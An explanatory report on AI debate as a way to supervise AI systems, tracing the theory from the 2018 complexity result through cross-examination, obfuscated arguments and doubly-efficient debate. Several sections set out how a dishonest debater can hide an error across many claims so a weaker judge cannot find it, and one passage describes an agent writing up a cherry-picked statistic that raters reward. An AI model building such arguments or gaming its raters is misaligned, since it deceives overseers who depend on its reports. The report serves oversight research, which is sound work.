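# Whether computational restrictions strengthened or weakened the case for AI debate

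## AI debate and its first guarantee, for debaters with unlimited computing power

AI debate is a proposed method for supervising AI systems on questions whose answers people cannot reliably check. Two AI systems argue over an answer, and a judge with far less computing power, ultimately a person, decides which of them wins. Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed the method at OpenAI in *AI safety via debate* (2018) and supported it with a theorem from computational complexity theory, which classifies problems by the time and memory needed to solve them. The theorem covers a very wide range of questions, but it assumes debaters with unlimited computing power, which no real system has. Since 2023, researchers have proved guarantees for debaters with limited computing power, but these cover fewer questions. Whether this change strengthened or weakened the case for debate depends partly on what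 the original theorem established.

### Outputs that people cannot check, and how a debate runs

Developers train many AI systems on human feedback. A person rates the system's outputs, and training pushes the system towards outputs that earn high ratings. This works as long as the person can tell a good output from a bad one. That is easy for tasks the person can demonstrate, such as labelling an image. A person can also recognise when some tasks are done well without being able to perform them; Irving and colleagues give the example of an oddly built robot doing a backflip. For other tasks, the person cannot judge even the finished product, because the flaw is too subtle or the behaviour too hard to follow.

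*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) describes a case of this last kind, in which an AI agent carries out a whole research project in quantitative social science. Suppose the agent computes hundreds of statistics on subgroups of the data and then writes up the most surprising one. The agent's paper may read perfectly well. An expert could find the problem by retracing every decision the agent made, but that could take as long as doing the project, and training needs thousands of ratings. If the raters only read the paper, they reward the agent for work that looks right.

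A second AI could point out flaws in the work, but its criticism may itself be mistaken, and the person may find it no easier to judge than the original work. Someone then has to criticise the criticism. Debate lets this exchange continue until it reaches a question the person can settle.

In AI debate, both debaters see a question, and each states an answer. They then take turns making brief statements, up to a fixed limit. The judge reads the exchange and names a winner, and one debater's win is the other's loss. By convention, Alice proposes and defends an answer, and Bob challenges it.

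Irving and colleagues illustrate debate with the question of where to go on holiday. Alice says Alaska and Bob says Bali, which sounds warmer, so a judge who stopped there would side with Bob. Alice replies that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. They continue until one of them has nothing left to say that would change the judge's mind. Neither lists every consideration that bears on Alaska and Bali. If Alice switches from Alaska to Hawaii halfway through, she loses, because Bali was a good enough answer to her first claim.

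That severity keeps debates short. The full reason for an answer is a tree containing every point, every reply to each point, and every reply to those replies. A debate follows one path down the tree, chosen by the debaters. If each debater always picks the strongest available reply, the end of that path is evidence about the whole tree. Similarly, a novice at the board game Go who cannot tell whether a professional's opening move was good can get evidence by watching two professionals play the game out and counting the score.

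The judge's verdict is also the training signal. The winner gets a reward and the loser a matching penalty, and a learning algorithm makes winning moves more frequent. One network can play both sides, as DeepMind's AlphaZero did when it learned Go and chess. Judging every debate would take people too much time, so Irving and colleagues suggest training another model to predict human verdicts and letting it judge most of them. After training, the user can take the system's opening answer without running a debate, because a system that has repeatedly lost by opening with refutable answers should have stopped giving them.

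All this depends on the claim by Irving and colleagues that in the debate game "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie." They treat this as an empirical question to be settled separately for each setting. Their theorem describes an idealised setting in which the claim is true.

### Completeness, soundness and the classes P, NP and PSPACE

A guarantee for debate has two parts. Completeness means that a debater who defends a correct answer can win, and soundness means that a debater who defends a wrong answer can be beaten. Both must hold against every strategy the other side might use.

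*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) states this guarantee using two numbers, *c*, which is above one half, and *s*, which is below it. Alice argues for yes on a yes-or-no question, and Bob argues for no. If the true answer is yes, an honest Alice must convince the judge with probability at least *c*, whatever Bob does. If the true answer is no, an honest Bob must keep the probability of the judge saying yes at or below *s*, whatever Alice does. When nothing in the game is random, as in the 2018 theorem, *c* is 1 and *s* is 0, so the honest debater always wins.

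A procedure runs in polynomial time if the number of steps it takes grows no faster than some fixed power of the question's length, *n*. It might take *n*³ steps, for example, which is a million when *n* is 100. An exponential-time procedure takes roughly 2ⁿ steps, which is about 10³⁰ when *n* is 100, too many to run in practice. Complexity theorists use polynomial time as a rough stand-in for what an agent with limited computing power can do, and in the 2018 theorem it represents the limits of the human judge.

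Three classes of yes-or-no problems matter here:

- P contains the problems that a polynomial-time procedure can answer unaided.
- NP contains the problems where every yes has a short witness that a polynomial-time procedure can check. Finding a school timetable without clashes may be very hard, but anyone can check a timetable that someone else has found.
- PSPACE contains the problems that a procedure can answer with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. Since the procedure can wipe its memory and reuse it, it may run for exponentially many steps.

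Every problem in P is also in NP, and every problem in NP is also in PSPACE. Nearly all complexity theorists believe the three classes differ, though nobody has proved it.

Irving and colleagues match these classes to ways of training an AI. In the table below, *q* is the question and *H* is the judge, a polynomial-time procedure that takes the question and the debaters' statements and outputs 1 for yes or 0 for no. Σ₂P is one level above NP in a hierarchy of classes that all lie inside PSPACE.

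| Who speaks | Form of the question | Class | Comparable training method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody; the judge answers alone | *H*(*q*) = 1 | P | Supervised learning, from examples with known answers |
| Alice, once | There is an *x* with *H*(*q*, *x*) = 1 | NP | Reinforcement learning, where one agent earns rewards |
| Alice, then Bob | There is an *x* such that for all *y*, *H*(*q*, *x*, *y*) = 1 | Σ₂P | Games of two moves |
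| Alice and Bob in turn, for polynomially many moves | There is an *x*₀ such that for all *x*₁ there is an *x*₂ … with *H* = 1 | PSPACE | Games of variable length |

The second row corresponds to ordinary human feedback. The AI may find things the person could never have found, but the person has to be able to check them. Giving Bob a turn, and then Alice another, extends the method to problems beyond NP.

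### The 2018 theorem and its proof

Irving and colleagues proved that for every problem in PSPACE, there is a polynomial-time judge for which optimal play, in a debate with polynomially many statements, gives the right answer. Optimal play means that each debater always makes a move that does as well as possible against a perfect opponent.

The original proof is two sentences long because it relies mostly on a textbook result. Any PSPACE question can be rewritten, in polynomial time, as a statement of the form in the last row of the table, with "there is" and "for all" alternating in front of a condition that is easy to check. This statement can be read as a game in which Alice picks the values that follow "there is", Bob picks the values that follow "for all", and the judge checks the condition once all the values are chosen. Alice can win whatever Bob picks if the statement is true, and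 Bob can win whatever Alice picks if it is false, which proves both completeness and soundness.

A game with three variables shows the mechanism. Each variable is 0 or 1, and the condition is that at least one of *x* and *y* is 1, and that *y* and *z* differ. Alice claims this:

There is an *x* such that for all *y* there is a *z* that makes the condition true.

Alice moves first and picks *x*. If she picks 0, Bob picks *y* = 0, and she loses whatever *z* she picks, because neither *x* nor *y* is 1. So she picks *x* = 1, which satisfies the first part of the condition. Bob may then choose either value of *y*, and Alice wins by choosing the opposite value for *z*. The claim is true, and Alice can always show it by playing well, although she loses if she opens carelessly.

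If the condition stays the same but Alice has to choose both of her values before Bob speaks, the claim becomes that there is an *x* and there is a *z* such that for all *y* the condition holds. This claim is false, and Bob can always show it by setting *y* equal to *z*, which makes the condition fail and Alice lose whatever she chose. In both games the judge reads three digits and checks one condition. With a hundred variables the judge would read a hundred digits and still check one condition, although the game could have gone 2¹⁰⁰ ways.

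A short game can settle a computation with exponentially many steps by repeatedly halving the part in dispute. Suppose Alice claims that a computer, started in a certain state, reaches another state after 2¹⁰⁰ steps. Bob disagrees, so Alice must name the state at the midpoint. If her claim is false, at least one of the two halves is false, and Bob picks a half he says is false. Alice then names the state at the midpoint of that half, and so on. After a hundred rounds they disagree about a single step, which the judge can check. The limit on memory matters because it keeps each state short enough for Alice to write out in one statement.

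Li and colleagues trace the basic idea of debate to the 1981 work of Chandra and colleagues on alternating Turing machines, idealised computers that make "there is" and "for all" choices in turn. The 2018 paper added the suggestion that one could train AI systems on such a game, with a person as the judge.

### What the honest debater has to compute

The judge's task in the theorem is easy, but the debaters' task is hard. In the three-variable game, Alice opened with *x* = 1 because she had looked ahead to all eight possible endings, given two choices for her opening, two for Bob's reply and two for her second move. Each additional variable doubles the number of endings. No known method for games of this kind in general avoids an exponential search in the worst case, and most complexity theorists think none exists.

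One example in *AI safety via debate* illustrates the burden with the question of how many prime numbers there are up to some limit. Suppose the limit is 16, where the true count is 6, and Alice claims 7. She has to split her claim, so she says there are 4 primes from 1 to 8 and 3 from 9 to 16. Bob challenges the second half. She splits it into 1 prime from 9 to 12 and 2 from 13 to 16, and Bob challenges the second part again. She says there is 1 prime in the pair 13 and 14 and 1 in the pair 15 and 16. Bob challenges the second pair, and she has to say that 15 is prime. The judge, who until now has only checked that the numbers add up, checks whether 15 is prime. It is 3 times 5, so Alice loses.

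Bob won because he knew the true counts and could therefore tell which half was wrong at each split. Those counts are easy to compute for 16 numbers. For all numbers of up to 200 binary digits, the debate lasts about 200 rounds and the judge still tests only one number, but the best counting algorithm that Irving and colleagues cite would need roughly 2¹⁰⁰ steps. An honest Alice has to do that work before she can state the count, and an honest Bob has to do it before he can name the false half.

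The theorem assumes that both debaters have this ability. Brown-Cohen and colleagues describe the same gap in terms of AI systems, writing that the honest strategy of 2018 has to simulate exponentially many steps of a computation. A debater without that power may know that an argument is flawed but be unable to say where. Researchers came to call this the obfuscated argument problem.

Debaters need enough computing power to work out the answer, even when they are equally strong. Irving and colleagues rely on self-play to keep the two debaters roughly matched, because a stronger Alice could tell lies that Bob cannot refute. But if both are too weak to count the primes, they cannot help the judge.

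### Cross-examination

The first extension of the theorem broadened its coverage while still assuming debaters with unlimited computing power. In *Writeup*, a 2020 account of debate research at OpenAI, Barnes, Christiano and colleagues had people play the debaters on tricky physics questions. Dishonest debaters repeatedly used ambiguous words to avoid being refuted. In one debate, about a floating iceberg with an air bubble in it, the dishonest debater argued that when the air escapes, the iceberg sinks lower, its displacement increases, and the water spills over. If "the iceberg" means only the ice, its displacement does increase, but the water need not spill. If it means the ice and air together, an increase in displacement would make the water spill, but no increase happens. Whichever step the honest debater attacked, the dishonest debater chose the reading that made it true.

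The remedy was to let a debater question a copy of the opponent from the moment the opponent made the claim. The copy does not know which step the honest debater will attack later. It has to pick a reading when asked whether "the iceberg" includes the air, and the honest debater then attacks the step that is false under that reading. If several copies give different answers, the honest debater shows the contradiction to the judge.

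Cross-examination also raises the theoretical limit on what debate can decide. Ordinary debate cannot go beyond PSPACE, because the winner can be found by trying every line of play in turn, which takes only about as much memory as one transcript. In the halving game, the states of the computation have to fit into the debate. When they are too long, Alice can only describe them vaguely, and she can change what she meant as she goes. Cross-examination lets Bob ask copies of Alice for any single digit of any state. If the copies consistently favour one answer for each digit, their answers amount to a full record of the computation, and Bob can find the faulty step in it. If Alice later departs from that record, Bob can ask fresh copies the same question until one of them contradicts her.

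Barnes and colleagues report that debate with cross-examination reaches the class NEXP, which contains all of PSPACE. NEXP consists of the yes-or-no problems where a proof of a yes answer may be exponentially long and may take exponential time to check.

The complexity class doesn't show how much this gain demands of Bob, who now has to find one wrong step in an exponentially long record that nobody has written down, and know in advance how Alice's copies will answer. Barnes and colleagues justified the second requirement by supposing that the debaters are copies of each other and that each knows everything the other knows. They also suspected that the resulting game has no equilibrium, meaning no pair of strategies that neither side would want to move away from, which would be awkward in a game meant for training. They explicitly called the assumption of unlimited debaters unrealistic.

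### Human judgement as an oracle, and why there are two debaters

So far the judge has been a program. No one can inspect human judgement the way they can inspect a program, and no known formula predicts whether a careful reader will call a contract clause fair or find a serious flaw in a study. Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore model human judgement as an oracle, which takes a single question and returns an answer, but whose workings are hidden. The judge in the debate is a simple procedure that can query this oracle.

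The debaters may also consult the box, which represents them predicting, from what they learned in training, what a person would say. When the judge consults it, a real person has to answer, which takes time and money. Only the judge's questions count as human labour, so a protocol in which the judge asks few of them stays affordable even if the debaters make many predictions. In this model, the correct answer to the main question is whatever follows from the box's answers, so if people are systematically wrong about something, their error becomes part of what counts as correct.

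The oracle also explains why the method needs two debaters, although one would seem to be enough. A theorem that Adi Shamir published in 1992, IP = PSPACE (IP stands for "interactive proof"), shows that a single untrusted machine with unlimited power can convince a polynomial-time verifier of the answer to any PSPACE question, provided the verifier may ask it randomly chosen questions. PSPACE is also the class of problems that debate covers. The PCP theorem (for "probabilistically checkable proof") shows that one can rewrite the solution to any NP problem so that reading three randomly chosen bits of it gives a meaningful check.

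Both theorems need to see inside the thing they check. Shamir's proof turns the logical condition into an algebraic expression that also has values for numbers other than 0 and 1, and the verifier catches lies by testing it at random numbers. Nobody can do this to a person's sense of fairness. As Brown-Cohen and colleagues point out, with results from 1994 behind them, both theorems are false when the computation may consult a black box. (There are special boxes for which they survive, but one cannot count on human judgement being such a box.)

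A simple example shows where the single machine fails. Suppose a contract has 2¹⁰⁰ possible applications, and the machine claims that a careful person would approve of every one, when in fact there is one exception. If the verifier asks the oracle about a thousand applications, the chance of finding the exception is below one in 10²⁷. The machine will not reveal it, and because the oracle's answers follow no known pattern, questions about the other applications would not expose it either. With Bob added as an opponent who gains by winning, he names the exception, and the judge needs to ask the oracle only one question to confirm that the claim is false.

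The proof of the 2018 theorem still holds when the oracle is a black box, because the judge checks the condition on only one finished line of play and may consult the oracle while doing so. No one needs to know how the oracle works. Bob must again find the one bad application among 2¹⁰⁰, and he can be relied on to do so only if he has unlimited computing power.

A single machine can sometimes convince a verifier without a competitor. Li and colleagues mention proofs from 2026, by Chen and colleagues, that achieve this for computations that consult an oracle, provided that either the result survives the corruption of a small share of the oracle's answers or the oracle has a particular algebraic structure. Competition is therefore needed when nothing further is known about the human judgement that the oracle represents.

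### What a theorem covers and what it supports

This report distinguishes the 2018 result's coverage, which is how many problems it applies to if its assumptions hold, from its support, which is how much reason it gives for using debate with real judges and systems that someone can build. A theorem can have broad coverage but provide little support.

The work that followed in 2020 largely measured the range of problems that proposals could solve. Evan Hubinger's post *Alignment proposals and complexity classes* (2020) ranked debate and several rival proposals by the class of problems each one "accesses". A proposal accesses a class if, for every problem in it, a person limited to polynomial-time computation can set up the training so that any model that is optimal under that training answers correctly. Hubinger notes that the person may still be unable to check the answer. The person has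 to know in some other way that the model is optimal.

A commenter on the post based an objection on that condition. The commenter assumed that physical machines cannot solve problems outside P, the class of problems solvable in polynomial time. At equilibrium, debate and its rivals would solve problems outside P, so no machine anyone builds will play the equilibrium strategy. The existing safety arguments are all about that strategy, so they do not establish that the machine people actually build is safe.

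A commenter replied in the same thread that trained models will of course not be literally optimal, but that it is still useful to know what would happen if they were. Engineers do trust a learning algorithm more when there is a proof that it would find the best strategy given infinite resources. The commenter also doubted that complexity classes describe people at all. The classes describe how the computation a problem requires grows with its size, whereas people are limited by time. A person can solve small instances of a problem that is hard in general, but cannot multiply a trillion numbers together, even though that problem is in P.

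Both commenters have a point, but the reply only partly answers the objection to using the theorem as a safety argument. A proof about perfect play guarantees nothing about play that falls slightly short of it. In the primes debate, a Bob who is nearly good enough can pick the wrong half once, and the lie succeeds. Irving and colleagues called the complexity results analogies, said that any practical system will play only approximately well, and knew of no theory showing that self-play converges to optimal play. The theorem supports a narrower claim, that a weak judge does not by itself prevent an AI from safely learning to solve problems beyond NP.

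The early experiment also could not show what happens when debaters fall well short of perfect play, because it was designed to approximate debaters who play almost perfectly. Two programs argued over which handwritten digit an image showed, revealing one pixel at a time to a classifier that acted as the judge and could see nothing else. The classifier was right 59.4% of the time when six pixels were chosen at random, and 88.9% of the time when the programs chose the six in a debate. Before each move, the programs searched through 10,000 continuations with direct access to the judge, and the game lasted six moves.

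In conference slides for their 2023 paper, Brown-Cohen and colleagues list what the 2018 model left out. Human judgement is noisy, and it is expensive enough that the exact number of questions matters. Real debaters also have limited computing power, and an honest one should be able to win however much computing power a dishonest opponent has. Meeting these requirements would give the case for debate more support, but the theorems that try to meet them cover fewer problems.

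This can be read either as the theory becoming realistic or as the theory gradually retreating towards questions that people could already have overseen without debate. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025) supports the first reading by claiming that its own restriction will be mild wherever many pieces of uncertain evidence decide a question, as in empirical science or legal argument.

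## Obfuscated arguments and debaters with limited computing power

OpenAI ran experiments with people as debaters in 2019 and 2020. The debaters were researchers and contractors who knew physics well, and the judges knew little, much as a human supervisor would know less than a future AI system. One debater honestly defended the right answer, and the other defended a wrong one by any means the rules allowed. The team settled on questions from *Thinking Physics*, a book of short, tricky problems that need careful understanding but little mathematics, including the one about the iceberg with an air bubble.

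Barnes and colleagues wanted honesty to have a clear, systematic advantage, so they aimed for judges to pick the right answer more than 90% of the time after reading for at most ten minutes. Early free-text debates did not work reliably, even when clever, motivated judges spent about an hour on them. Dishonest debaters ignored questions, pretended to misunderstand them, or answered with new ones. Judges hired online were often inattentive, so the team later accepted only those who got all five questions on a critical-reasoning test right and at least one easy physics question wrong.

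The team also tightened the rules so that in each round, a debater supported a claim with two to four smaller claims, all within 250 characters, and the opponent could object to any of them. One disputed claim then became the subject of the next round, and the final round decided the whole debate. The team still had to settle who should choose the disputed claim, since a dishonest debater could keep returning to a harmless question until time ran out. *Debate update* (Barnes and Christiano, 2020) describes the solution, which was to deduct a small part of a debater's score for choosing. An honest debater who knows where the error is can lose points several times and regain them on reaching it, while a dishonest debater who attacks a sound argument keeps losing points without finding an error.

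This works only if the honest debater knows where the error is.

### Errors that nobody could locate

Barnes ran into this problem while playing both sides of a debate about how far water squirts from two pipes. She was confident that without friction it squirts equally far from both, because otherwise someone could build a perpetual motion machine. The dishonest side appealed to Bernoulli's principle, which implies that the pressure in a fluid is lower where the fluid flows faster. It argued that the pressure is higher in one of the pipes and that higher pressure makes water squirt further, so the water from that pipe goes further. When she argued the honest side, Barnes was fairly sure that this was wrong, but she could not find the faulty step. She could still have told the judge about the perpetual motion machine, but the judge would then have had to weigh two large arguments as wholes,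 which debate is meant to make unnecessary.

Barnes and Christiano reported that, as far as they could tell, a dishonest debater could build an obfuscated argument of this kind for every physics question they studied. They wrote out examples about the iceberg, a train on a circular track and a ball on a string, and saw no easy way to find the errors except by checking every claim. At the early splits, it was unclear which half contained the mistake.

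The judge could not identify obfuscated arguments by their length, because honest arguments were long too. One honest argument had about 30 claims with less than half of it written out. At the points where this argument reached the judge, the debaters' largest disagreement was between a probability of about 100% and one of 96%. The judge would often have needed to be at least 99% confident to favour the honest side, which Barnes and Christiano thought was probably too much to expect.

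The evidence for this is informal. Barnes and Christiano published no win rates, and when a reader asked whether other experts had tried to find the errors, one of them replied "not systematically." In an interview with Filan (2021), Barnes said the team had not robustly shown by experiment that debaters can generally build obfuscated arguments. They had invented some, looked them over, and concluded that a person could get good at making them with practice. The experiments are good evidence that the problem can arise outside mathematics, but they do not show how often it would arise between trained AI systems, which might be better than people at building such arguments.

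### The primality example

Prime numbers are a cleaner example. A prime has no factors except 1 and itself, and any other whole number above 1 is composite. Computers can quickly tell whether a number with hundreds of digits is prime. But nobody knows a comparably fast way for an ordinary computer to find the factors of a large composite number, and RSA encryption depends on this.

A test can show that a number is composite without finding a factor. If 221 were prime, dividing 2²²⁰ by 221 would leave a remainder of 1, by Fermat's little theorem. The remainder is 16, so 221 is composite, but the calculation doesn't reveal its factors, 13 and 17. The Miller-Rabin test is a stricter version of this check that uses randomly chosen numbers in place of 2. A composite number has at most a one in four chance of passing each round, so its chance of passing 50 rounds is below one in 10³⁰.

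Suppose Alice claims that a large number *x* is prime, when it is the product of two large primes. Alice and Bob can both run the Miller-Rabin test, so both know she is wrong. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* describes how she can defend the claim anyway. She divides the possible factors into intervals and claims that none of them contains a factor of *x*. Bob picks an interval to dispute, and Alice divides it into smaller intervals and makes the same claim about each. This continues until one candidate is left, which the judge can check with one division.

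Alice only has to cover candidates up to the square root of *x*, because the smaller factor must be among them. Her claim is then false for exactly one interval at the first split, and Bob has to choose the interval containing the factor at every split. With ten intervals per split and six splits, Bob has a one in a million chance of reaching the factor by guessing. He could instead try all million candidates in advance. But Barnes and Christiano's example is RSA-2048, a 617-digit number whose square root is about 10³⁰⁸. A debate about it would take about 308 splits, and Bob would almost never win by guessing.

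If Bob could reliably choose the right interval, he would have found a factor of *x* by the end of the debate. A fast winning strategy for Bob would therefore be a fast method of factoring, although the original question was easy. Alice doesn't need to be able to factor *x*, because she makes the same claim about every interval without knowing which one is false. The claim by Irving and colleagues that lying is harder than refuting a lie fails here, even though the debaters are equally strong and both know the right answer.

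The problem does not depend on cryptography. Barnes and colleagues describe a debate about how many numbers in a long interval have some property. Both debaters know the true total, but they can only estimate the count for part of the interval unless that part is very short. Suppose Alice claims eight too many. She estimates the count in each half, then raises both estimates equally until they add up to her total. Both halves look equally inflated, so Bob has to guess which one to dispute. Each split therefore halves the excess in the disputed part on average, and after ten splits the average excess is 1/128. By the time the part is short enough to count, Alice's figure for it is probably correct.

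### The problem as first posed

A judge who rejected every long argument that the opponent says contains an error somewhere would avoid being fooled, but would also reject honest arguments. Suppose Alice now truthfully claims that *x* is composite, and supports this with a primality test and a proof that the test works. A dishonest Bob can reply that the proof contains a mistake he cannot find, as an honest Bob had to say about the intervals.

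In this case the judge has a way out. Alice can explain that a mistake in a short proof is much easier to find than a factor of *x*, so Bob's failure to find one counts against him. For this reason, Barnes and Christiano did not expect the primality example itself to defeat debate. They were worried about cases where no such explanation is available, and they posed the problem as one of telling two kinds of argument apart:

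- In an obfuscated argument, both debaters know that the conclusion is wrong. A few false steps are enough to make the argument fail, it is too long for anyone to find them by random checks, and neither debater knows where they are.
- In an honest argument of the same form, both debaters know that the conclusion is right. But a few false steps would have been enough to make it fail, it is also too long for random checks, and the dishonest debater claims that it contains such steps without saying where.

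Both cases also require that the honest debater cannot convince the judge that the opponent would have found a flaw if there were one. The two arguments then look nearly the same to the judge, because every step of the honest one is correct and so is almost every step of the obfuscated one. If one of a million steps is false, the judge has to check half a million for an even chance of finding it. Anyone who could check that many steps would not need a debate, as Barnes and Christiano point out, because the debaters could write out their arguments in full and a model trained to imitate a human checker could read every line.

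The original problem therefore concerns completeness as well as soundness. Refusing to trust long arguments protects the judge from Alice's lies but also prevents Alice from establishing many truths. In a 2025 comment on Brown-Cohen and Irving's *Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025), Barnes repeated that she had always regarded the problem as one of completeness.

Many of these truths may be things an AI system learned from examples. Barnes gave Filan the example of a model that relies on a rule of thumb because the rule worked throughout its training. To defend the rule in a debate, the model would have to state how well the rule worked on each half of the training data and let the opponent challenge either figure. A model that learns efficiently has discarded those details. Neither debater can then find an error in the figures, even if both are right to rely on the rule.

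One reader of *Debate update* suggested that the honest debater start a debate about whether the opponent's argument is obfuscated. The reply called this the obvious next step, but warned that the honest debater's reasons may be hard to defend. For example, a physicist may find an approach suspicious only because similar ones have turned out messy before, and a judge who has not worked through those problems cannot check that impression.

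### Can a debater build such an argument for any claim?

Barnes and Christiano sketch a general method. The debater starts with an answer to defend, true or not, and picks a related subclaim. The subclaim should probably be true if the answer is right, and have about an even chance of being true if the answer is wrong. It should also be something an honest debater might say and substantial enough to support the answer. The debater then argues that the subclaim is true and that the answer follows from it, and defends both statements in the same way. After many repetitions, the debater either is defending something true or has collected so many useful falsehoods that the original answer is easy to support.

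A version in formal logic shows how the error can be spread across statements. Let *F* be a false claim, and let *A* be a claim that, as far as either debater knows, has an even chance of being true. Alice asserts *A* and "if *A* then *F*." Her first statement is wrong if *A* is false, and her second is wrong if *A* is true, because a conditional is false exactly when its first part is true and its second part is false. Bob knows that one of the statements is wrong but has no reason to attack one rather than the other.

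Alice can split both statements again. To defend *A*, she picks another claim *B* with even odds and asserts these two things:

1. If *B*, then *A*.
2. If statement 1 is true, then *A*.

She defends "if *A* then *F*" in the same way with a third claim, *C*. Exactly one of the four resulting statements is false, and each is equally likely to be the false one. After twenty levels of splitting, there are more than a million statements, and still only one is false.

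This construction shows that logic alone does not prevent a debater from hiding an error, but it is far from a usable argument. Its final statements are still about *A*, *B* and *C*, whose truth nobody in the debate knows, so a judge could not settle them. They also don't sound like anything an honest person would say. To fix both problems, the informal method has to find, at every level, plausible subclaims that the debaters cannot decide but that eventually break down into claims a judge can decide. Barnes and Christiano do not prove that such subclaims always exist.

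A comment on *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments*, a 2024 post that extends the work of Brown-Cohen and colleagues, suggested that obfuscated arguments may be possible only in particular, recognisable circumstances. The liar has to spread a small chance of error over a great many claims. This is easy with intervals of possible factors, but may often be hard elsewhere, because a lie split into many claims soon contradicts itself. The reply distinguished weak obfuscation, which is common, from the primality case. When the task is to find the best of something, Alice can offer her best answer so far while suspecting that more work would find a better one, and Bob can usually win by doing that work. In the primality case, a little more work doesn't help Bob, because there is a very wide gap between having no factor and having one.

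It is therefore still unclear how common obfuscated arguments are. The primality example proves that they exist if factoring is hard, and the physics debates suggest that they occur in ordinary language. Either is enough to rule out a general guarantee for debate in its original form, because such a guarantee would have to hold for any argument Alice chooses.

### What remains of the 2018 theorem

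The 2018 theorem is still true, but it assumes optimal play. In a debate about intervals of factors, optimal play requires Bob to name the interval that contains the factor. With realistic computing power Bob cannot do that, so the theorem cannot be used to predict who wins.

Nobody had expected to build debaters with unlimited computing power. Barnes and Christiano explain that the hope was for models with clever internal ways of representing a problem. Such a model might reach an answer whose full explanation in human terms would be exponentially long, then explain only the parts its opponent disputed. By the end of 2020 they thought this too optimistic. A model's shortcuts can let it answer a question without helping it find the error in an argument that takes a different approach, just as the Miller-Rabin test can show that a number is composite without showing which interval contains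 a factor.

Barnes and Christiano concluded that, with limited debaters, people can essentially trust only conclusions that the honest debater has enough computing power to verify. For polynomial-time debaters, this reduces the range from PSPACE to MA. MA resembles NP, except that the procedure that checks the witness may use randomness and only has to be right with high probability. They offered this as an analogy and did not prove that other forms of debate can't do better.

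### What to compare later guarantees with

Every later guarantee for limited debaters covers less than PSPACE, which the 2018 result covered. Comparing them with that result is useful only for measuring how much of the original ambition survives. Anyone who trusted debate because it seemed able to settle questions with exponentially long arguments should have become less confident in 2020. The later theorems did not cause that loss, because the 2018 coverage had never applied to debaters that anyone could build.

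The 2018 theorem is the baseline for judging whether a later theorem improved the guarantee for debaters with limited computing power. It guarantees them a right answer only on questions where the honest debater can compute a winning reply to anything the opponent might say, and it does not identify those questions. Some questions that are easy to answer, such as whether a number is prime, are not among them. In the original kind of debate, Alice splits a claim into subclaims and Bob picks one to pursue. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* states that this protocol is either unsound or requires the debaters to expand the whole tree of subclaims, in which case following a single path saves them no work.

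This sets the baseline so low that almost any theorem would count as progress. A fairer baseline is what limited debaters could already do in 2020 without a new theorem. Another reader of *Debate update* proposed that each debater start by writing out a complete argument in language the judge understands, and that the opponent then quote any passage that is contradictory or unsupported. According to the reply, this works wherever the argument is short enough to write down, and is close to how debate would probably run in practice. A later protocol improves on this proposal if it provably needs less human judgement, or if it can handle arguments too long for the debaters to write out.

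## Guarantees when the honest debater has limited computing power

Doubly-efficient debate works much like that reader's proposal for written arguments, but it comes with proofs. Brown-Cohen and colleagues released it in November 2023 and presented it at the International Conference on Machine Learning in 2024. It is called doubly-efficient because the honest debater needs only polynomial time and the judge needs much less.

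The main example is an AI that drafts laws or contracts. Misplaced commas in such documents have cost companies and governments millions of dollars. A skilled drafter can also do harm on purpose. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* gives the example of Robert Moses, who held no elected office but drafted New York laws in which a few key phrases gave him enormous power, more than the legislators who passed them realised. To be sure of an AI's draft, expert lawyers would have to read all of it, and this would produce a single training example.

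### Three costs

The definition of a debate protocol now includes three quantities:

- the time the honest debater needs
- the time the judge needs
- the number of human judgements, meaning questions that the judge puts to the human-judgement oracle

In a doubly-efficient protocol, the honest debater's time is polynomial in the length of the question. The judge's time grows at most linearly with the length of the question and of the oracle queries. The number of human judgements grows more slowly than the work of solving the problem, and ideally stays constant.

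Completeness and soundness have to hold against opponents with unlimited computing power, so only the honest debater has to manage with limited time.

The work required depends on *T*, the number of steps in a procedure that would settle the question if someone carried it out in full, asking a person whenever it called for judgement. The 2018 theorem allowed *T* to be exponential, but doubly-efficient debate requires *T* to be small enough for the debaters to carry out the procedure themselves.

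### Judging one passage out of 1,024

Theorem 5.1 of the paper covers any question that a procedure settles in *T* steps with memory of size *S*. Up to a fixed multiple, the honest debater needs time *T* log *T* and the judge needs time *S* log *T*. The number of human judgements is constant. For a procedure of a million steps, log *T* is about 20, so the honest debater needs perhaps 20 times as long as it would take to solve the problem directly.

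Suppose a contract has 1,024 passages. The review procedure takes them in order, asks whether a careful person would accept each one, and keeps running notes. The contract passes if every passage is acceptable. Alice claims that it passes, and Bob disagrees. The debate then runs as follows:

1. Alice states what the notes contain after passage 512.
2. Bob carries out the review himself, predicting what a person would say about each passage. He compares his notes with Alice's and names the half where her account goes wrong.
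3. Alice states what the notes contain in the middle of that half, and Bob chooses again. After ten choices, one passage is left.
4. The judge checks that all the notes are in a valid form and asks a person about the remaining passage. Alice wins if the person's answer leads from her notes before the passage to her notes after it. Otherwise Bob wins.

The person judges one passage, and would still judge only one if the contract were sixteen times as long, though the debate would take four more rounds.

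This is the halving game used to prove the 2018 theorem, applied to a shorter computation. Bob can identify the faulty half by redoing the work in it. The halves shrink each round, so his total work is only a small multiple of *T*. An honest Alice runs the review once and provides whichever notes are needed in the debate.

Unlimited computing power doesn't help a dishonest debater here. If Alice's account starts with the real contract and ends with a wrong verdict, at least one step must be wrong, and Bob can find it by rerunning the review. If every step is right, a dishonest Bob has no error to point to. Irving and colleagues claimed that refuting a lie is easier than lying, and for these questions that claim can be proved.

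Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026), in *How to Avoid Debate*, object that debate assumes two AI systems of equal ability, one of which is truthful. Doubly-efficient debate doesn't need equal ability, as long as the honest debater can carry out the procedure, but it does need one debater to play the honest strategy. Brown-Cohen and colleagues argue that training will encourage this, because the debater with the right answer can always get the higher expected reward by playing honestly within the time limit. This shows that honest play is rewarded, but a learning algorithm may still not find it.

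The judge's work still grows with the length of the contract, because the memory of size *S* holds both the contract and the notes. This part of the work is mechanical and doesn't need a person. With only one untrusted machine, the best method that Brown-Cohen and colleagues cite takes the judge time of order *S*² times a power of log *T*, and it fails if the procedure consults an oracle.

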